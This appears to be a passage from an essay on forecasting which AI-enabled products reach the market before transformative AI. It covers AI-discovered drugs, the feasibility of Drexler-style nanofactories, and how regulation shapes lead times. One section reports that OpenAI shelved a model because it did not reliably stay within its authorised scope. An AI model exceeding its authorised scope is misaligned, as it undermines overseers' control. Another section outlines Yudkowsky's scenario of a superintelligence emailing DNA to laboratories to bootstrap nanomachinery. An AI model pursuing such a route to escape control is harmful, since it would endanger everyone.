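The phase 1 result is encouraging. If the true success rate were 70%, a group of 24 drugs would do this well only about 4% of the time. The phase 2 result could easily be chance, because four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 30% would take roughly 170 finished trials. Insilico's own scientists accept that AI-discovered drugs have so far failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

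This pattern may arise because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and these companies have been using AI to design well-behaved molecules. Phase 2 also tests whether blocking the chosen target helps against the disease. Even an excellent molecule will fail if the target is wrong, and many AI-discovered drugs have used already known targets. If AI raised only the phase 1 success rate, from 70% to 88%, the share of drugs that reach the market would rise by about a quarter. Rentosertib matters more than its small trial would suggest because AI also chose its target.

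### Before or after transformative AI

Most of these results are consistent with Yudkowsky's view of what could happen before AGI. Protein designers have many examples to learn from and a quick way to check their work, and a binder does something that natural proteins already do. Zasocitinib is a good example of "mostly human plus one thing", and so is the enzyme search if Finkelstein is right about it. The nanomachinery that Yudkowsky did not expect before AGI is far more advanced than anything in these experiments.

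Gradualists would also have expected all of this before transformative AI, and with more confidence. Claude did better on RBX1 than the people who had competed, which is the sort of result Ngo expected. Anthropic launched the research product Claude Science in 2026, though it still blocks life-science research in its most capable model because of the risk of misuse. The binder campaign counts slightly against the threshold view, since one general system did planning that would take a specialist weeks. But the system used tools that people had built, in a field whose concepts people already understood.

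Forecasters' differences over the two drugs have more to do with timing than with how much AI contributed to each. Someone who expects AI research to be automated first, and superintelligence by the end of 2028, should expect zasocitinib to reach pharmacies before transformative AI and rentosertib not to, even though AI did far more of the work on rentosertib. Forecasts of broad automation first, or of slow adoption over decades, leave enough time for both drugs, and for the Alzheimer's drug if somebody can find the right target. At rentosertib's pace, a project that started now would need at least six years even with no gaps between its stages, so it could not reach the market before late 2032.

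## Whether nanotechnology could be designed before general AI

The nanomachinery that Yudkowsky did not expect before AGI would be a form of *molecular nanotechnology*, which means machines that have every atom in a planned place and can manufacture things. It differs from the fine particles that companies already sell as nanotechnology, for example in sunscreen. Molecular nanotechnology became the standard example of an upper bound because a working version would probably transform the world and requires an engineering science that nobody has yet. With drugs, it is hard to tell slow design from slow approval. Molecular nanotechnology seems to avoid this problem, since an AI could in principle finish the design long before any regulator saw a product.

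### Drexler's factories

Chemists normally mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed controlling the collisions with machinery, a process called *mechanosynthesis*. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule by a handle and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Other machines would then join small parts into larger ones until they had made objects big enough to see. Drexler wanted to build the machinery from stiff, diamond-like ("diamondoid") materials, because heat makes everything jiggle at this scale and a soft arm would miss its target.

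The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that later tried to carry out these ideas, describes a factory that might fit on a desktop. It would need electricity, cooling and simple molecules such as natural gas or propane. Drexler calculated that such systems could double their own machinery in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become a billion kilograms in three and a half days. Supplies and cooling would run out long before then, but if they lasted, even a factory a hundred times slower could reach a billion kilograms within a year.

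### The route through proteins

The first arm is hard to build because no arm exists to build it with. In 1981 Drexler suggested starting with designed proteins, since cells already make protein machines with atomic precision, and Yudkowsky has a similar route in mind. In an older version of his route, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the sceptical 2023 essay *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a superintelligence learns to predict protein shapes and emails DNA sequences to laboratories. The laboratories send back proteins that, when mixed, form something like an artificial ribosome (ribosomes link amino acids into proteins in cells). The superintelligence controls this device with sound and uses it to build a second generation of machines, which builds a third, which builds diamondoid machinery.

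So far AI has made real progress only on the first step. In the binder test described above, 27% of Claude's designs worked. If a protein machine needed 20 new parts, and each had a 27% chance of working, the chance of all 20 working first time would be less than one in 200 billion. Someone who could test the parts one by one would need only about four attempts at each. These parts would also have to do something much harder than binding, so the real figures would be worse. This suggests that even a very good designer would need a laboratory, and that partial successes would come first.

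The step from protein to diamond is more doubtful. In the essay, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, asks why a tool would work better when held by a wobbly biological machine than on a precise, computer-controlled probe.

### Fingers, water and the 2006 review

The best-known critic of Drexler's chemistry was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom around the reaction site, and that these would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers and instead bring one reactive molecule to one site. He added that ribosomes show that molecular machines can assemble things. *grey goo is unlikely*, which is sceptical of self-replicating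 nanobots, mentions the complaint that Smalley argued against an unworkable approach that he had invented himself.

In their last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley said that anything working like an enzyme or a ribosome needs water, and so could never make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use mechanical positioning instead of a solvent. Biochemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents, so Smalley was wrong that all enzymes need to be surrounded by water. But that finding does not show that Drexler's solvent-free chemistry would work.

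Smalley's point about stickiness has held up better. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes a simulation of one of the simplest useful steps, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction doesn't exist at this scale, so the tool has to bond to the carbon and then break the bond at the right moment. The carbon attaches to the surface easily. A machine could supply the energy needed to pull the tool away, but ripping the carbon back off the surface takes less energy than leaving it there. Two loaded tools also tend to fuse if they touch, and a tool can ruin itself by taking hydrogen from its neighbour.

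In 2003, the US Congress asked for an official opinion on a related question. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that molecules that assemble themselves are a feasible way to make materials and fairly simple devices. But self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If one joint in a million goes wrong, nearly every device with a thousand joints works, but only about one in 22,000 devices with ten million joints comes out perfect.

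The National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate, efficiency or range of reactions that Drexler's factories would eventually achieve, though it did not call the factories impossible. It said that the calculations used accepted science but that few experiments had tested the key ideas, and that showing a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which came 54 years before a rocket reached orbit, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

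The committee recommended funding experiments. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* shows how supporters interpreted this recommendation. Nine years later, Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible or how to develop it.

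### The missing examples

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo asked what people would know by the end if they invented nanotechnology. Yudkowsky answered that it would be roughly *Nanosystems*, "but, like, the real thing", corrected for whatever Drexler had got wrong. He expected it to contain equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has thought of yet. He and Ngo agreed that AlphaFold can't supply these, and Yudkowsky said this was why DeepMind "did not take over the world last year".

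Ngo still expected people to do more with narrow systems by combining them. One system might predict a protein's shape, another its movements, and a third which experiment to run next. Yudkowsky objected that any system trained to supply missing examples would need those examples itself. His objection applies when real tests are expensive and simulation would take an infeasible amount of computation.

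This is a good objection if the system has no other source of information, but sometimes it has one. A Go program can produce millions of useful games by playing itself, because the rules determine who won. AlphaFold 2 is a closer comparison. DeepMind trained it partly on about 350,000 of its own predictions, keeping the confident parts, and this made it more accurate. But it first needed protein shapes measured in the laboratory, so its predictions added to the laboratory data and did not replace it.

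The most important exception for nanotechnology is that a computer can use the laws of physics to calculate what small groups of atoms will do, without any laboratory data. Engineers can train a neural network on those results and apply it to larger machines. Ngo's chain of narrow systems could therefore get further than Yudkowsky's reply suggests, if the calculations are accurate and what the network learns from them carries over to the whole machine.

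Someone would still have to decide what to build. Ngo described two pictures of how scientists do this. In the first, they deliberately form and test hypotheses in pursuit of a goal. In the second, progress depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences in the world. A narrow AI might manage the second kind of science. Yudkowsky told Ngo that only the first picture is true, because insights come to people who were looking in the right places. Ngo thought the first was probably truer of human scientists, but wasn't sure how much of this was due to evolution not having shaped people for science. He also wondered how much of the appeal of Yudkowsky's case came from an intuition that intelligence is magic.

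### What a simulation costs

Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to include every possible arrangement of all of them together. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons together then have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, possible arrangements, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

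Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular is density functional theory, which works mainly with the overall density of electrons and needs an amount of computation that typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. For a much more accurate method, which chemists treat as the gold standard for small molecules, the computation grows with the seventh power. Doubling the number of atoms therefore multiplies the computation by 2³ = 8 with the first method and by 2⁷ = 128 with the second. The system in the last row of the table is about the size of one of the arms in *Nanosystems*.

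| Atoms | Cost proportional to size | Cube | Seventh power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 4 million | 40,000 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10³² |

If 100 atoms take an hour, the whole arm takes about seven billion years by the cheaper of the two methods.

Learned approximations have changed this a good deal. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released the results of more than 100 million density functional calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion hours of processor time. A network trained on such data predicts the forces on atoms thousands of times faster than these calculations do, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. Researchers have run such networks on tens of millions of atoms, so the size of Drexler's arm is no longer the obstacle.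 In June 2025, Microsoft researchers presented Skala, which uses accurate calculations on small molecules to improve density functional theory itself. Its average error on a standard test was about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual threshold for chemical accuracy.

But even this error matters when a factory has to get nearly every step right. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in an energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fivefold, and an error of five changes it more than 4,000-fold. Networks trained on density functional theory also reproduce its errors, which tend to be worst for the stretched and half-broken bonds that mechanosynthesis depends on. Results can also vary greatly with the simulation method. In the first simulation of the carbon-placing tool, a version with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, but in a later, more advanced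 simulation it succeeded every time. titotal doubted the second result, while a commenter on LessWrong thought the first simulation had neglected vibrations.

Simulation would also be slow. A simulation of moving atoms advances by about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, and Drexler's arm would take about a millionth of a second to place one molecule. Simulating one placement would therefore take about a billion steps, or about three years at ten steps a second.

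A designer doesn't always need to simulate every atom, as car design shows. Drexler preferred stiff parts and wide safety margins partly so that rough calculations would be good enough. Learned approximations make it much easier to reject bad designs, as they do for proteins, but they can't yet replace experiments, especially for reactions that nobody has carried out.

### Ten months on diamond

titotal thinks that cleverness was not what stopped the one serious attempt. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complex structures with it, run many tools in parallel, and then assemble a factory. It hoped to finish all but the factory by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its listed publications appear to be entirely theoretical, and only one experimental team joined, under the physicist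 Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham.

Moriarty's team started on diamond in 2008, and after ten months it had a few blurry images of the surface. The team made these images by scanning the surface with a very fine tip, which has to end in a suitable arrangement of atoms. On silicon, a damaged tip can be repaired by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the researchers had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon and managed to flip pairs of atoms on its surface between two positions using mechanical force alone. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

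A better theory of tools would not have helped much while researchers could not see whether the tools worked. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. AI might speed up some calculations and help to prepare tips, but people would still have to order equipment, make samples and work out why experiments failed.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this misses the main question, which is whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would be diamondoid. He expected superintelligences to use people as their hands, or to build an automated laboratory within a year or two. titotal put the chance that a diamondoid factory is possible at 10% or less, but was over 95% confident that *some* self-replicating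 machine more impressive than bacteria is possible.

Their disagreement is almost entirely about what happens after transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo accepts that ordinary human science probably won't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes. So people who expect a threshold, people who expect gradual progress and people who doubt the chemistry can all predict that nanofactories won't be on sale before transformative AI arrives. This makes nanotechnology a safe upper bound on what would be commercialised by then, but a poor test of their theories, because the lack of a nanofactory might be due to shallow AI, slow laboratories or the laws of physics.

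Forecasters would learn more from a smaller milestone, such as using a scanning probe to assemble a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Moriarty pointed out in 2023 that nobody had yet done this. A protein machine with several newly designed moving parts would be another good test, because current AI is much closer to designing one.

### What people had built by 2026

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field still in its early stages, with scattered specialist uses and a literature full of old speculation. The most precise work is on silicon. Researchers cover a flat silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a probe, and let other atoms attach in the gaps. In 2004, a group in Australia used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites. By the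 end of 2025, the Sydney company Silicon Quantum Computing had built a small quantum processor, with 11 quantum bits, from phosphorus atoms placed this way. The processor is a working device made with atomic precision, but the probe used to make it is a large laboratory instrument that cannot build another probe.

DNA gives researchers more freedom to build in three dimensions. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, they mix one long strand with a couple of hundred short ones. Each short strand sticks to two or more distant stretches of the long one and pulls them together, so the choice of short strands determines the final shape. Researchers have folded DNA into boxes, flasks and a device that attacked tumours in mice, and in 2022 a German team reported a rotary motor. The German company GATTAquant sells DNA origami as tiny rulers for checking microscopes. But these structures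 are much floppier than diamond, and none is a general-purpose factory.

Chemists have also built a molecular arm that picks up a small cargo, swings it across and puts it down when they change the acidity of the solution. A commenter on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* counted two or perhaps three private companies pursuing mechanosynthesis. Nobody has publicly shown that they can build a machine of Drexler's kind, or even a part of one that can make other parts.

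### Published odds

Enthusiasts have been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The most careful published estimate is from Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate who had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject. His "wild guess" in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* is a 1 to 2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 in the absence of transformative AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports his overall estimate of 4 to 5% and his warning that it is unstable.

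Together, the two figures show that Snodin's forecast relies little on AI. If transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040, and it did arrive by then, his figures would give nanotechnology only about a 7 or 8% chance by the same date. Kokotajlo's 50% is much higher, though he assumes a million cooperating superintelligences.

Forecasts on a play-money market were even more optimistic. In April 2025, the question *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?* stood at 45%. To count, a system would have to make complex, very high-performance products for at most $1,000 per kilogram and produce at least its own weight in them every three days. Few people had traded on the question, and it would resolve yes even if superintelligence did all the work.

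Snodin's 1 to 2% is the most relevant of these figures to which technology comes first. Automated research could bring nanotechnology much closer, but *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* points out that research automated to that degree would already be transformative.

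## How regulation and institutions decide what is sold

Some products, such as nanofactories, aren't sold because nobody can build them. Yudkowsky thinks many others aren't sold because the law gets in the way, even though people know how to make them. In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, he said "bureaucratic sclerosis" holds back GDP more than the limits of technology do. If he is right, a forecaster can't predict what companies will sell just from what AI will be able to do.

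### Possible but not legal

When Ngo asked for examples, Yudkowsky named mRNA vaccines, houses and cities. He argued that AI smart enough to build houses wouldn't necessarily raise GDP, because factories could already make homes cheaply but conventional builders had successfully lobbied to get this banned. He exaggerated the ban, since American factories still ship roughly 100,000 homes a year. But they shipped more than five times as many in the early 1970s, and zoning rules now keep such homes out of many towns.

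In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky put rough numbers on the idea. He said that GDP could already be twice as high if it were legal to build houses and hire people. AI short of AGI might raise that potential GDP to four times the current level "if it was legal to do things", but it would not make them legal. The forgone gain would therefore grow from one year's GDP to three, while actual GDP hardly moved. Companies would put their effort into "less regulated, less real parts of the economy", such as the AI companions he had already predicted. He could imagine AI lowering GDP by 5% if language models became able to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically.

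This argument is separate from the one about shallow and deep thinking. It gives Yudkowsky another reason to expect a sudden change, because nanomachines that eat the biosphere don't need regulatory approval. Rohin Shah said the argument moved him somewhat towards expecting "less deployed stuff before scary stuff is around". Ngo agreed that regulation is a huge problem but didn't think it was nearly severe enough to cause a fast take-off, though he said he had no strong arguments for this yet.

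### Three cities and a disputed estimate

The best-known estimate of what building restrictions cost comes from *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019), which studied 220 American metropolitan areas between 1964 and 2009. When business booms in a city that restricts building, house prices and wages go up but few extra workers can move in, so people who would have produced more there stay in less productive places. The paper estimates that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated housing like the median American city, GDP in 2009 would have been 8.9% higher assuming workers moved freely, or 3.7% higher assuming many were reluctant to move.

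The economist Bryan Caplan noticed that these figures didn't match the growth rates in the same paper. For example, growth of 1.49% a year instead of 0.795% makes an economy 36% larger after 45 years, not 8.9%. Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* gives his corrected gains of 36% and 14%, and says that Hsieh and Moretti both accepted them.

Greaney (2026) raised a second, more serious problem in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment on the original paper. He tried to reproduce the 3.7% and found instead that freer building would lower output. He traced the difference to errors in the code, and also found that the result depended on the unit used for population in the model.

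In a simplified example, the unit used to measure population determines whether a reform raises or lowers house prices. Suppose a model sets prices in a city at L^γ, where L is its population and γ measures how tightly it restricts building, and a reform cuts γ from 1 to 0.5. If L is the city's share of the national population, say 0.04, prices rise from 0.04 to 0.2. If L is the same population in thousands, say 10,000, prices fall from 10,000 to 100. Takahashi (2025) points out in lecture slides, *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, that the original paper sets the total population to one, so every city's population is a fraction.

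Greaney changed the model so that the choice of unit no longer affects the result. In the revised model, freer building raises output by about a hundredth of the published figure. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023) reports that an earlier draft put the gain at 0.02% of GDP. The last column of the table shows how many separate reforms of each size would be needed to double GDP.

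| Estimate for the three cities | Rise in GDP | Reforms needed to double GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by Caplan, workers move freely | 36% | 3 |
| Corrected by Caplan, workers reluctant to move | 14% | 6 |
| As published, workers reluctant to move | 3.7% | 20 |
| Greaney's 2023 draft | 0.02% | About 3,500 |

Hsieh rejected Greaney's critique of his work in a negative referee report, which Bet On It published. He says Greaney left out economy-wide effects that make the choice of unit harmless. The journal that published the original paper has since published Greaney's comment, which counts in favour of the critique.

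A gain as small as 0.02% still looks odd, because if 5% of Americans moved and each earned 5% more, GDP would rise by about 0.25%. Market Urbanism explains that in this kind of model, each newcomer lowers wages in the city she joins and raises them in the place she leaves, so the effects nearly cancel. Real cities may gain more because productive people learn from one another. But between half and two thirds of the wage differences between places may exist only because different kinds of people live there.

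Even the largest of these figures doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim of a doubling. They don't refute it either, because they cover only the gains from letting more people work in three cities and leave out the benefits of cheaper homes, new towns and freer hiring. Law plausibly holds back a lot of output, but his figure for how much is a guess.

### Adding up the years

Regulation can keep a product off the market in time without affecting GDP very much. The earlier timing rule for AI-designed products applies here too, with *s* for the year in which work starts and *L* for the lead time in years:

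*s* + *L* < T(transformative AI).

The table applies this rule to four products started in January 2026. The last three columns show whether each product goes on sale before transformative AI, if that arrives at the start of 2030, 2035 or 2050.

| Product | Lead time | On sale | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 years | Early 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New drug | 9.8 years | Late 2035 | No | No | Yes |
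| Driverless taxi service | 11.8 years | Late 2037 | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear reactor | 17 years | End of 2042 | No | No | Yes |

The software figure runs from the middle of 2020, when GitHub started experimenting with GPT-3, to June 2022, when it put its coding assistant, Copilot, on general sale. The taxi figure runs from January 2009, when Google started its self-driving project, to October 2020, when the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The reactor figure runs from August 2006, when the owners of Vogtle 3 in Georgia applied for a site permit, to July 2023, when the reactor began commercial operation. Each of these figures comes from a single example, which is a poor guide to an average, and a company that copies Waymo's methods could presumably move faster. The drug figure is an average, but it covers only drugs that succeed.

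*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimates that only 8.5% of drug candidates get from laboratory work to the market. If candidates failed independently, developers would need 26 for a 90% chance of at least one success. But candidates for the same disease often share a mistaken theory about its cause, so they tend to fail together.

A forecaster who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive can still use the rule. If she gives each of the three dates a one-third chance, the software has a 100% chance of coming first, and each of the other products has a 33% chance if it succeeds. Cutting the drug's lead time from 9.8 years to 8.9 would double its chance to 67%, because the drug would then arrive about a month before the 2035 date. Cutting the reactor's lead time from 17 years to 12 would leave its chance at 33%.

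### Where a drug's ten years go

Companies often start one phase of trials before they have finished the last, so adding up the full lengths of the phases gives too long a total. Counting from the start of each stage to the start of the next, the figures in Sertkaya and Berger come to about 117 months:

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | 27% |
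| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 14% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 23% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 22% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 14% |

Human trials account for about 60% of the time it takes to bring a drug to market. FDA review accounts for only 14%, which includes months the company spends preparing answers. If AI made the laboratory work instant and the FDA approved every drug on the day the company applied, the trials would still take 5.8 years, so a drug started in January 2026 would go on sale in late 2031.

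In the past, faster review has done little to shorten the total time drugs spend in trials and review. According to Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009), the average review had fallen to 1.1 years by 2005–07, but trials had become longer, so the two together still took about eight years. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, and found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval, with no clear trend over the decade. A 2026 white paper from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers, still puts the median at about eight years and says that the slowest quarter of drugs often take 11 or 12 years or more.

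Biology accounts for only part of the years that trials take. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats each patient for 52 weeks, while the average phase 3 lasts 38 months. The rest of the time goes to finding hospitals and patients, waiting for the last recruits to finish, analysing the data, and often running more than one trial (companies run an average of 2.7 phase 3 trials for each application). Drugs for rare diseases take about a year and a half longer than others, even though their trials are smaller, and Brown and colleagues suggest that one cause is the difficulty of finding patients.

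Regulators also decide what a trial has to show. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, and asks for firmer proof later. Brown and colleagues found that drugs on this route spent about three years less in development than comparable drugs. Part of that gap may arise because very promising drugs are more likely to get on this route. But three years is more than twice the average FDA review, so a forecaster who looks only at review time will miss most of the effect of the FDA's rules.

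The fastest drug in the study was osimertinib, for lung cancer, which went from its first human trial to accelerated approval in 984 days. If a drug that started in 2026 took the average time in the laboratory and then matched osimertinib, it would go on sale in the spring of 2031. That would be well before transformative AI if it arrived in 2035, but too late if it arrived in 2030.

### The vaccines of 2020

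Covid vaccines reached the public far faster than any of these drugs. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use 11 months later, in December. Yudkowsky's claim that people can already design a vaccine in a day is therefore close to the truth for a familiar kind of virus. Nearly all the remaining time went on testing, manufacturing and getting permission.

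Companies and governments saved time by doing steps in parallel. They planned large trials while small ones were still running, and built up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments covered much of the financial risk. Regulators read data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete application. None of this needed better science, so it is good evidence that institutions can move about ten times as fast as usual when they want to.

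The pandemic also made the trials quicker. More than 43,000 people took part in the main trial of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, and so many people were catching Covid that 170 cases turned up within a few months. The placebo group had 162 of them and the vaccine group had 8, which left little doubt that the vaccine worked. An Alzheimer's trial can't go this fast, because doctors have to wait for the untreated patients to get measurably worse.

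Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the pandemic. Yudkowsky said the FDA had at first stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests, while the government's official tests were giving bad results. The best rule he could find was that governments will do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way". Ngo suggested that governments will accept enormous losses from restricting new technology to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't fit how the tests were handled, and that if Ngo's rule were right, governments would have banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Although the vaccines had already arrived, neither used them as an example of quick approval. The FDA blocked useful tests in February and authorised two vaccines in December, so a forecaster should allow for a very wide range of lead times in an emergency.

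### Reactors and driverless taxis

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay about whether governments could hold back AI, uses nuclear power as its main precedent and reports that American utilities began building no reactor between 1978 and 2013 that they went on to finish. Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, took from 1973 to 2016 to build. Even countries that kept building reactors mostly use types that date from before 1970.

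The essay blames ever stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The rules certainly raised costs, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects much more expensive. Vogtle 3 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The commission took about four years to grant its main licence, and construction then took ten. In China, which has a very different legal system, the first reactor of the same design, at Sanmen, took more than nine years to build. Chinese companies now usually build reactors in five or six years, with experienced crews and suppliers. American rules may have done most of their damage by preventing anyone from gaining that experience.

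Governments sometimes loosen the rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That deadline would have saved about two and a half years on the Vogtle plant's main licence. Even with that saving, a project that began in 2026 and otherwise moved at Vogtle's pace would not sell electricity before 2040.

Law delayed the first driverless taxis much less. Arizona had welcomed the cars since 2015 and required very little paperwork, yet Waymo still needed almost 12 years of work to offer the public a service there, mainly because the driving was difficult. Baidu, in China, started in 2013 and got permission to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, about nine years later.

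Regulation has affected the spread of driverless taxis a good deal, but it mattered less for commercialising them, because that needed only one willing state. In California, Waymo needed permits from two agencies, and it could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Two months later, a car from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept growing, and said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

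### What would limit a very capable AI

All of these lead times come from projects that people ran, mostly without much help from AI. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, asks how far AI could shorten them if it were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies. He lists five things that would still hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow, machines run and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
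- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence alone would not help much.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks such constraints have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
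- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Only the fourth item on Amodei's list is about regulation and institutions. The first two also account for much of the time a drug trial takes, so the list is a useful correction to Yudkowsky's view that bureaucracy is what limits vaccines and houses.

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, which is consistent with how trial sizes are calculated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each of two groups, where *d* is the size of the effect compared with the normal variation between patients. The trial needs about 800 patients in all if *d* is 0.2, but only 50 if *d* is 0.8. More effective drugs could therefore shorten trials without any change in the law, because far fewer patients would have to be recruited, although each patient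 would still have to take the drug for just as long.

He expects that powerful AI could develop a drug from start to finish in about a year, and could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. It would do this partly by finding ways around the limits, for example by designing cell experiments that better predict results in humans, or by helping to set up new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. These drugs can come before transformative AI only if powerful AI takes some years to change the world. In that case, a drug whose development starts after powerful AI arrives could reach the market before one started ten years earlier.

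Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes money if people believe that AI will soon do great things for medicine. He raises this himself, saying that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. His financial interest is more reason to doubt his estimate of five to ten years than his list of obstacles, because the list makes his product look less powerful. He is also a former biologist, and the Covid vaccines are a precedent for the one-year drug, though only in a pandemic.

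### When the developer holds the product back

Christiano argues for gradual progress on the assumption that a company with a useful AI will want to sell it. In 2026, AI companies began to keep some abilities off the market although no law required them to. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

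According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had withheld only part of GPT-6 Astra because it was worried about misuse by customers, but its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model might do by itself, which left no part of it that was safe to sell.

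Restrictions like these delay commercialisation after demonstration in a new way. A reactor or a drug is usually late because somebody still has to build or test it, whereas a withheld model already exists and could go on sale within days. Its release date is therefore almost impossible to forecast from the state of the technology. A company can also use a model internally without selling it. If AI research is automated first, this would let AI get much better while even less of the improvement reached the market than *AI 2027* described.

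Withholding a model doesn't always mean that fewer products reach the market before transformative AI. If safety worries also slow the training of new models, transformative AI may arrive later, and drugs and taxis that don't depend on the newest AI will have longer to reach the market. Competitors may also sell what one company won't, although a rival that builds an equally capable model will face many of the same dangers, as Anthropic's block on life-science research shows.

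### Whether the rules would give way

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that people will change the rules once AI makes keeping them expensive enough. On this view, some people will campaign against a law that costs a country half its GDP, and more will if it costs three quarters.

The record of drug regulation gives this reply only modest support. Delay has long been expensive. Companies have paid $100 million or more for an FDA voucher that cuts the agency's target for reviewing a drug from ten months to six, which Brown and colleagues calculate is nearly $1 million for each day saved. Despite incentives of that size, the median development time has stayed near eight years for two decades. The rules did change quickly in 2020, when delay was visibly killing people every day. This suggests that rules change more readily in response to a crisis than to a large but invisible loss, as Yudkowsky's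 forgone quadrupling would be.

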